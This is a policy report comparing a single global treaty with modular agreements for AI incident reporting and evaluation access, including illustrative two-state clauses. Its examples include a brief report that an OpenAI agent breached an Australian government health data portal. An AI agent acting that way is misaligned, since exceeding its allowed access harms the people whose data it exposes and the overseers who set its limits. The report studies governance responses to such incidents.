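# International agreements on AI incident reporting and evaluation access: one global treaty or modular agreements among smaller groups of states

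## What the agreements are meant to do and the forms they can take

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they, or the companies under their law, will build, test and use AI systems. Governments particularly want such agreements to provide for incident reporting and evaluation access. Incident reporting means telling an authority, another state or another company about an AI incident or a near miss, by a set deadline and in a set form. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have done so. Evaluation access is the ability of an outside tester to examine a model, including before release or with its safeguards switched off. States could pursue both through a single treaty open to all states, or through smaller agreements that different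 groups of states adopt as they need them.

### Why national law leaves a gap

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body, usually from a company, within a fixed window after a qualifying incident. Information sharing runs continuously and in several directions among developers, researchers and governments, while incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The slides warn against treating a reporting duty as a substitute for the capacity to respond, since a state can receive a report on time and have nobody able to act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on older safety-critical industries and gives reporting two purposes,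 learning and accountability. Reporting between states has a more urgent purpose, which is to give them time to prepare.

The developer has most of the relevant information. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested ten AI incidents against a set of criteria for international escalation and found a class of cases in which the developer sees the triggering event but never the harm. A company may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that an intruder has copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), while any injury happens outside its systems. The victims' government can see the harm, such as a hospital network going down, but may not know which model was involved, or whether one was.

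Legal power over a developer belongs to its home state, the state whose law governs it. That state can order the company to hand over its logs or let a tester in. It can also shut foreigners out, as the US government did in June 2026 with a directive that stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. SecurityWeek reported that at that month's G7 summit the French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition of danger but called the reaction "strictly nationalist". A home state could presumably use the same power to bar foreign testers.

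AI incidents may harm people in any country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes the Paris Declaration of November 2026, in which governments and companies call the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) "inherently global".

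Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so other governments usually depend on a foreign company for information and on a foreign state to compel its disclosure. They do have some leverage over companies that operate in their markets. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires such companies, including foreign ones, to report serious incidents. But laws that rely on market access are more effective for products sold in that market than for models still being tested abroad.

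Other states also cannot rely on the home states' own rules alone. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a column of October 2026, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some US states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House has since hardened its language, with its Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI) describing reporting as a national security duty and not a voluntary step. However, UA.News, in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, found no account of how anyone would monitor the requirement or punish breaches. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe an oversight system split among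 several ministries and agencies, with no central body dedicated to AI safety.

Evaluation has its own gap, because the United Kingdom has more money for government testing than the United States but far fewer models to test. According to figures cited by Lee and Hedlin, US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a budget of almost $90 million a year, about six times the $15 million budget of the main US federal testing centre. However, "notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and a budget is only a rough measure of skill.

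Missing information does not, however, explain every international failure. Users of Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of roughly 6,700 an hour according to Gomez and colleagues, and the problem was visible worldwide. A commentary in Just Security calls this an easy case, since no country protects child sexual abuse material as expression, and argues that the global response still failed, with national authorities acting separately. A reporting treaty would not have fixed that. The case for reporting agreements is strongest when only the company knows the facts at first.

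### The legal forms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, that its parties intend to be binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* takes this definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and adds that "agreement", "convention" and "charter" can all be names for a treaty. States usually sign a treaty and then ratify it, which is their formal consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met. A state can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

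A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details for later. It normally contains objectives, broad commitments, and bodies such as a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat (Villalobos and Maas, 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). Like any treaty, it is binding once it takes effect, even if its commitments are vague. The details come in protocols, which are further treaties with specific duties. A protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it, and in most cases only members of the parent convention may join. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, under which states concluded the Montreal Protocol two years later. Some conventions combine the two stages. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for transport straight away, because states agreed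 on them, and left liability to a protocol.

Non-binding texts are quicker to conclude. A non-binding declaration records shared aims and becomes a political promise when states adopt or endorse it. A memorandum of understanding usually sets out working arrangements between governments or agencies and takes effect on signature, without ratification. The UK Parliament's guide to its procedure classes memorandums as political commitments, not legal ones. Australia's foreign ministry supplies wording for them in *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*. Under that wording, a memorandum begins on the date of signature and creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Disputes go to consultation, never to a tribunal, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

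Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on its title, and their intention can be hard to establish. The United Nations guide includes memorandums in a survey of binding instruments, although Britain and Australia generally use that title for non-binding agreements. It also treats the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China as a full treaty. The UN's International Law Commission is still working on the question, and Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements to it in June.

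Two further terms describe how negotiators build a text, whatever its legal force. A modular agreement deals with one or a few tasks and can stand alone or combine with others. It may be a treaty or a memorandum, and its legal effect depends on which. A model clause is ready-drafted text that different groups of states can insert in their own agreements. It has no effect until an agreement containing it takes effect. The Australian memorandum is an example of such text, with blanks for the place, the date and the other language.

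### Three choices inside "global or modular"

Negotiators can decide separately how many states may join an agreement, how many subjects it covers, and whether it is binding, and real agreements exist in every combination. The usual contrast between a comprehensive global treaty (binding, open to all states, and covering many AI matters in one text) and modular agreements among smaller groups treats these three decisions as one.

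| States | Subjects | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, or open to all | Many | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Statement of the Paris AI summit (February 2025) |
| Many, or open to all | One | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Paris Declaration on frontier AI (November 2026) |
| Two, or a closed group | Many | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI (2023) |
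| Two, or a closed group | One | UK–China Joint Declaration on Hong Kong (1984) | US–China channel for AI incidents (announced September 2026) |

Some of these placements are debatable, since what counts as "one subject" depends on how finely one divides subjects. The nuclear convention is the important entry because it is open to all states but covers only one subject, so it fits neither side of the usual contrast between a comprehensive global treaty and narrow agreements among small groups of states. The Council of Europe's convention also fits neither side. It is binding and broad, but Villalobos and Maas class it as closed because a state outside the original group can join only with the unanimous consent of the parties.

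Agreements can also change form as they gain members or subjects. The Hiroshima code began with the seven governments of the G7, and more than 50 countries now take part in the wider process, according to *Governance by Design* (2026). A framework convention can start with almost no detail and add subjects one protocol at a time, which makes it a global treaty with modules inside it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* claims that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how far an agreement should eventually reach.

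Distinguishing between membership, subject matter and legal force matters most when interpreting evidence. Suppose two governments conclude a memorandum on incident alerts in three months, while a treaty on many subjects among 150 states takes ten years. The memorandum may have been faster because it had only two members, covered one subject, or was not binding. Someone who credits only the small membership may recommend a small binding treaty, which could take as long as any other treaty.

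### Five tests

The first thing to check about an agreement is its coverage, meaning whether it includes the states that matter for its task. Reporting and access agreements both need the home states of frontier developers. Reporting agreements also need the states likely to suffer the harm, and access agreements need those with competent testers. An agreement can have many signatories and still lack important states. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed the February 2025 statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Small groups can have the same problem. Villalobos and Maas think present tensions may allow substantive agreements only among like-minded states, meaning those that already share enough interests and trust to agree on a given task. A group chosen that way could easily lack either the United States or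 China.

The speed of an agreement should be measured from the first serious proposal to a working system, because signing alone doesn't provide warnings. The US–China channel shows how long this can take. In 2023, the two governments met near San Francisco and discussed an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly when the Chinese side turned the conversation to US export controls. In November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026. They announced the channel that September. In mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow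 an alert, as reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two states discussing one subject, with no binding text, therefore needed almost three years to reach an unfinished arrangement. Rivalry and a change of government explain much of the delay, and a larger negotiation would have faced those too.

The depth of an agreement is how much it changes what its members do. A binding agreement can still be shallow. Villalobos and Maas judge that the duties in the Council of Europe's convention mostly repeat existing international rules, and they list exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. The last exception would exclude much of what a foreign evaluator most wants to see. Non-binding agreements can be just as shallow. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports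 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the dialogue with China to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release. Governments can do that without giving foreign testers access to any model.

Compliance is whether members keep their promises and whether others can tell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates agreements whose members can check on one another from those that rely on trust. Breaches are easier to detect for evaluation access than for incident reporting. A tester knows immediately when a company refuses access, but a government that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether there were no accidents or one was concealed. The home state may not know either if its own law does not require companies to report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed by VOA, therefore puts domestic reporting duties first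 and the agreed threshold for notifying the other country second.

Agreements are compatible to the extent that a state can belong to several of them without contradictory duties, and can use a report or test result prepared for one in another. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* observes that existing approaches to reporting and escalation vary widely, and this leaves gaps when incidents cross borders. Terms can differ even within a single arrangement. In the official texts compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". Both governments evidently mean the same technology, but a third state that wanted to match its reporting rules to theirs would need a shared definition of an incident, which neither announcement provides.

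## What a comprehensive global treaty would contain

Researchers have produced the most detailed designs for a comprehensive AI treaty. The convention that governments have concluded, at the Council of Europe, requires much less than any of these designs. The designs differ mainly in what they would control, which largely determines what each would offer a government that wants incident reports or access for its evaluators.

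### Three designs by researchers

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention. Where states already agree, its main text would contain detailed duties and a way to check compliance from the start. Elsewhere, it would contain broad commitments, with details left to later protocols. The subjects could include prohibited uses of AI, safety standards, joint research, benefit sharing and emergency response. The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. To encourage states to join, members could make access to their markets depend on meeting international standards, and could reserve some benefits of AI for states that keep their obligations, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian technology.

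The proposal contains little on incident reporting or evaluation access. Its list of subjects includes emergency response but not a duty to notify other states of an incident, and "AI safety and model evaluation" appears only as an example of a later protocol. A government that joined such a convention might therefore wait years for rules on either.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a narrower and stricter instrument, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance practices. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits and could order a developer to pause if the risks were unacceptable. Developers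 would therefore have to give evaluators access to build a model above the threshold. The paper's abstract does not list incident reporting among the treaty's elements, and a foreign government would not learn from audits alone that a released model had failed.

Compute is an attractive trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. But researchers disagree widely about the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty. Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, and one paper in the review recommends revising them as often as every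 couple of months. States could not ratify amendments that often, so the treaty would have to let an international body change the number. A compute threshold also suits audits better than incident reports, since a model below it can still cause harm.

The power to pause raises a harder problem, because it depends on evaluations that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a test result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Some researchers would therefore require the developer to prove that its model is safe, while others expect that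 governments will have to prove it is dangerous. The institutes would need to settle this before ordering their first pause, because it determines whether an inconclusive test can lead to one.

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers. It would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Developers could freely train models using fewer than 10²² operations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the member state would have to report the run to the agency before it began. Members would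 prohibit larger runs unless the agency's executive council approved an exception by a two-thirds majority.

The agency would have deeper access than any existing evaluator can demand. Each report would include all the training code, and agency staff would have supervised access to all the data. They could ask for copies of the model at different stages of training, including the final version, and could order a pause if they saw worrying capabilities. The agency would keep this information to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give every member enough to judge the finding. Other governments would therefore rely on the agency's inspectors, and these provisions give their own testing institutes no access.

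The reports in the draft's article on training concern planned training runs, not accidents. The closest thing to an incident report is a member's duty to tell the agency if it discovers a run above the limit. The draft is also of limited use to a government that only wants to examine the models companies are building now, because the government could not get that access without accepting a ban on most new frontier models. The draft's limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

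If Anyone Builds It presents all this as one text for illustration but expects that in practice different treaties would cover different parts, so even the most ambitious of the three designs would probably not end up as one comprehensive treaty. It compares this with nuclear weapons, where separate agreements created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), restricted the spread of weapons and cut the American and Soviet arsenals.

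### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it.

Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to these, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use. The duties apply directly to public authorities. Each member can apply the same duties to private companies or address the risks by other means.

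None of this requires members to notify another state of an incident. They report to a conference of the parties on how they are carrying out the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. They must also exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights "as appropriate", but the convention sets no deadline and doesn't list events that would trigger an exchange. Foreign evaluators have no right under the convention to examine a model, and each member arranges testing under its own law.

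Villalobos and Maas add that the convention focuses less on the risks of the most advanced models and may adapt poorly as the technology changes. Its members could write a protocol on reporting or evaluation, but the convention's exceptions for national security and unreleased models might limit what the protocol could cover.

### Which governments want more

The clearest official support for a global institution is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The text makes three requests:

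- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
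- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had endorsed the Call at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The launch list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

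The absent states matter more than the length of the list, because they include the home states of most frontier developers and one of the best-funded government testers. Most of the endorsers would suffer from an incident abroad and would need others to tell them about it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave roughly this reason for joining. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes him as saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

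UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. His statement, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces, focuses on the request for an institution. Støre compared that institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA dates from 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its inspection work, so states can set up an institution before they agree on everything it will do. But the Call asks states only to "explore" an institution. It is non-binding and specifies no thresholds.

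President Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme". Without the United States, a treaty could still set common definitions and let members warn one another about harm on their own territory, but it could not oblige the US government to share what American companies know or to give foreign testers access.

A smaller group of states has since gone further with companies than with a global institution. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call among the efforts it builds on. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the declaration on 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also accept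 independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities.

The French group CeSIA complained that this declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is fair, since nothing in it is legally enforceable. But leading American developers made promises under it while their own government stayed out, which a treaty between states could not have achieved.

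The Call and the Paris declaration are also relevant to the framework convention that Villalobos and Maas want. Villalobos and Maas would put detailed duties in the main text wherever states already agree, and their evidence of agreement in 2024 was largely a set of UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Those adjectives provide little basis for a detailed duty. Incident reporting and independent evaluation now have explicit support from more than 20 governments, so by the same reasoning both belong in the main text rather than in a later protocol. However, the states with the most to disclose are not among those governments.

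### The case for one treaty

The main argument for a global treaty is its coverage. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe from the gravest AI risks unless they cooperate, because those risks cross borders. Scholefield and colleagues add that a state may fear giving its rivals an advantage if it regulates alone, and that each state may then neglect safety to keep up. A treaty removes this reason to delay regulation if it binds all the competitors, but not if it binds only a few allies.

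Smaller agreements could also divide states into rival blocs. Villalobos and Maas describe a plausible split in which the United States and its allies agree on model safety but do little to restrain their own companies, while China leads a group of excluded countries that puts more weight on sharing benefits. An incident might then be reportable in one bloc but not in the other. A single treaty could give all its members the same definition of an incident, but negotiators would need to put it in the main text, because states may ratify some optional protocols and not others, or attach reservations to them.

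The argument I find most persuasive on fairness concerns states without AI industries.

A state that joins a small agreement later usually has to accept terms that others wrote. A framework convention lets every party help negotiate the protocols, and it limits how freely powerful states can choose new partners for each issue. The Call's request for trusted evaluation in every region reflects the same concern. Members can still have unequal influence, however. In the MIRI draft, each member has one vote in the general conference, but the executive council, which approves surprise inspections, reserves five of its 15 seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

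### How long treaties take

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the Call by warning that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carry on undisturbed. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks. The national enforcement he proposes is as much an alternative to an agreement among a few states as to a global treaty. It would also leave most other countries dependent on the EU and the US for information.

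The record of earlier treaties gives the objection only partial support.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted or opened for signature | Entry into force | Time from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years |
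| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | April 1997 | November 2001 | July 2004 | 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | February 2022 | December 2024 | Requires 40 ratifications | Almost 3 years to the text alone |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | May 2025 | Requires 60 ratifications, after adoption of an annex | Over 3 years to the text alone |

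The number of states involved does not explain these differences. The nuclear convention is open to all states and took three months, while the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe negotiated with a few outside countries, took seven years. The nuclear negotiators had a single subject and were responding to the Chernobyl accident that April. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy their stockpiles and admit foreign inspectors to industrial sites, and its negotiators also had to work through the last decade of the Cold War. Six treaties are too few to prove a rule, and the list omits negotiations that failed, but they suggest that states could agree on incident reporting fairly quickly after a serious accident, and that evaluation access, which is closer to inspection, would take longer.

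A framework convention may also enter into force long before the protocols that contain its most important duties. Villalobos and Maas report that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two main protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol was much faster, taking effect about four months after its parent convention on the ozone layer. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be slow as well. If she is right, a framework convention would postpone the argument over evaluation access without making it easier to resolve.

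The Pandemic Agreement is the closest recent parallel, because its hardest question was also about access. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen hold samples and genetic data that others need, and many of them want a share of the resulting vaccines in return. Negotiators could not settle the details, so the World Health Assembly adopted the main text in May 2025 and asked a working group to bring an annex on pathogen access to the assembly of May 2026. The United States did not take part in the adoption, having left the talks that January. The agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex.

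This arrangement resembles the remedy that Villalobos and Maas propose, which is a named follow-up text with a set date. The arrangement pressures negotiators to finish, but it also delays the rest of the agreement until they settle the most disputed part. An AI treaty built the same way would delay incident reporting until states agreed on access to models. Negotiators could avoid this by letting the reporting duties take effect independently.

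## What modular agreements and model clauses would contain

Separate agreements would let governments start exchanging incident reports while they still disagree about access to models. But each agreement would need its own rules on secrecy, membership and withdrawal, which a large treaty could set once.

### How a modular agreement works

A modular agreement can be short because it covers only what its task requires. An agreement on incident reports needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a contact point in each capital, but it can leave out topics such as AI and employment. Negotiators write the main duties as model clauses so that a government can offer its next partner the same wording. They put details that differ between partners, such as the names of the authorities, in an annex. This saves work only if the partners don't change the clauses. If a government changes "serious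 harm" to "significant harm" to satisfy one partner, it must administer two definitions, and its companies may have to report different events under each.

Agreements between states don't normally bind companies directly, so each member needs a national law that requires developers to report to its own authority and to admit testers. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* illustrates why national law matters. When Grok's users were producing sexual images of real people, xAI blocked the practice only in the countries where it was illegal. A state without a reporting law can expect to have few reports to share, and the United States still has no such law at the federal level.

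The agreement also needs a rule for how states can join later. Without one, each new state has to negotiate with the existing members, and the text may change each time.

Canada's recent statements with other governments contain little that a third country could copy. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers "committed to explore" collaboration, including on frontier models designed for safety. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* says that the two countries intend to bring their AI safety institutes closer together. Such statements may lead to useful contacts between officials, but they don't specify what to report or by when.

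### An illustration for two states

The following clauses are illustrative and do not come from any existing agreement. State A has several frontier developers. State B has none, but it has a capable AI security institute, and its hospitals and banks depend on models from State A.

| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes serious harm. A "near miss" is an event that could have done so. The duties below apply to both. |
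| Deadline | Each party sends a first notice within 48 hours of learning of an event that may affect the other, and a full report within 30 days. |
| Content of a report | The first notice gives the developer, the model, the time of the event, the known or expected harm, the steps taken so far and an official to call. |
| Confidentiality and limits on use | The receiving party protects the report as it protects its own classified information. It uses the report only to prevent or reduce harm, never to penalise the company, and passes it to no other state without the sender's consent. |
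| Access for testers | Each party ensures that developers under its law let the other party's institute test frontier models before release, on terms no worse than those for its own institute. |
| Recognition of results | Each party accepts the results of tests that the other's institute conducts by the methods in the annex. It may repeat a test if it gives reasons. |
| Accession | Another state may join by accepting the whole text, once both parties confirm that it has the necessary laws and secure communications. |
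| Review and exit | The parties review the annex every six months and the text every two years. Either may leave on six months' notice, but must continue to protect the information it has received. |

Suppose a developer in A discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been harmed yet, so a definition limited to completed harm would give B no warning. The near-miss wording covers the theft. Without a shared definition, officials in A could in good faith treat the theft as a police matter, and B could not accuse them of breaking a promise. The parties would still have to agree on a reporting threshold, meaning how serious an event must be before the duty applies.

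The agreement's 48-hour deadline starts only when A's authority learns of the theft. If A's national law gives the company 24 hours to report, A's authority knows by Tuesday morning and B must hear by Thursday morning, three days after the discovery. If the company doesn't report the theft, the 48 hours may never start, so B should ask to see A's national reporting law before it signs. Without any deadline, officials might delay notice until an investigation is complete, often with good reason, because first accounts of an accident tend to contain mistakes. The illustration allows for this by separating a quick notice from the full report.

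The list of what the notice must contain prevents A from meeting the deadline with one uninformative sentence. B's officials need to know whether their hospitals use the stolen model, what the thief could do with it and whom to call. They don't need the full technical history on the first day, and a longer list would delay the notice.

Developers will probably care most about confidentiality and the limits on use. A report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. B's intelligence services could exploit it, or B's regulators could fine the company based on its own report. A company that fears either will be tempted to say as little as possible. B could keep a report secret and still use it against the company, so the clause also restricts what B may do with the information.

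States already make agreements that could support this clause. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026) describes a Canada–France security of information agreement, announced in June 2026 but not yet in force then. It is meant to ease exchanges of classified information in several fields, including AI. Two states with such an agreement could refer to it for how to handle secret reports. They would still have to write the limits on use, and probably an exception for emergencies, because the wording in the table would stop B from warning a neighbour about an imminent attack until A consented.

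The access clause gives B's institute a right to access that it would otherwise have to request from each company. Its promise of equal terms gives B nothing if A's own institute has no access, so B would want the annex to state a minimum level, such as the right to test a model with its safeguards off. A's security laws could also prevent access. The US directive of June 2026 that kept foreign nationals away from Anthropic's most powerful models would have excluded B's testers unless the agreement exempted them. According to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, researchers want deep access, but companies object that opening their models too far would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. The parties could partly meet that objection by extending the confidentiality clause in the table to cover what testers learn.

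Without recognition, A's regulator can ignore B's test findings, and a developer may have to go through nearly identical tests in both countries. But evaluation methods are still immature, so A would be reckless to accept every result B produced. The annex limits recognition to methods both institutes trust, and the right to repeat a test protects A from mistakes.

The accession clause requires a newcomer to accept the same text as the founders, so that it cannot receive warnings while refusing to send them. It also gives A and B each a veto over new members. The veto protects the secrecy of reports, but either state could use it to exclude a country for unrelated political reasons. If countries could join without conditions, A might share less because it would no longer trust every recipient.

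Regular review matters more here than in most agreements because a list of test methods written in January may be useless by December. Without an exit clause, a dissatisfied party may stop reporting without announcing it, which is worse for its partner than an open departure because the partner would still be relying on warnings that no longer come. Information already shared needs protection after either party leaves, or each would hesitate to send anything it would not want the other to publish later.

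Governments could divide this text further. Two states without testing institutes could leave out access and recognition and adopt the rest as a reporting agreement. So could two rivals, such as the United States and China, that want warnings from each other but would not let each other's testers examine their models. Every version should include the clauses on definition and confidentiality. A reporting duty has no clear scope without a definition, and a state that doesn't trust its partner to keep reports confidential will report as little as it can.

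### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

The Paris Declaration is probably the closest governments have come to a multilateral text on both reporting and evaluation. It is non-binding, and the French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Official lists of the signatories differ:

- **9 November, Canada.** NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces the list from the Canadian prime minister's office. It has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also has four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.
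- **10 November, the Netherlands.** The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine states. It has nine companies, without Sakana AI, and no civil society organisations.

The declaration remains open to new signatories and Canada expected to update its list, which may explain the three additional states but not the missing company. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain took part in the meeting, and Global News also counts Japan among the endorsers, so nine is the better figure for the states. Britain's presence is important because its AI Security Institute is well funded. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended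 the meeting.

The declaration's three main commitments concern the evaluation of frontier models; the responsibility of each signatory according to its role; and information sharing, reporting and early warning.

These commitments vary in how firmly they are worded. On evaluation, the signatories "agree to publish" their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Those are definite actions, but each signatory can decide what counts as sensitive, and the text says only that the repository "could" include stress-test results and other material. On responsibility, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting down the operations they control, including during training. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including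 across borders.

The language is weakest on reporting, which the signatories elsewhere call urgent. They say they are committed to early warning in general, but on particulars they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. ABC Color reports that the signatories will study the creation of such a mechanism, which is slightly firmer than what the text says. The most definite promise under this heading concerns whistleblowers, for whom governments "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels. Whistleblowers could use these to reveal an incident that a company has hidden, but the promise wouldn't oblige any government to tell another.

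Developers also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse a particular tester and argue that it had kept its promise, because the declaration names nobody to decide what is appropriate. The reference to existing practices may also let a company that now gives outsiders little access continue as before. The text doesn't mention testing with safeguards off, and it gives foreign institutes no particular rights.

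In one passage that looks stricter, the signatories commit to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. The effect depends on those authorities having standards, and the declaration doesn't specify which country's authority is competent when a developer is based in one state and sells in another. An American company whose government has set no standard could claim to be complying already.

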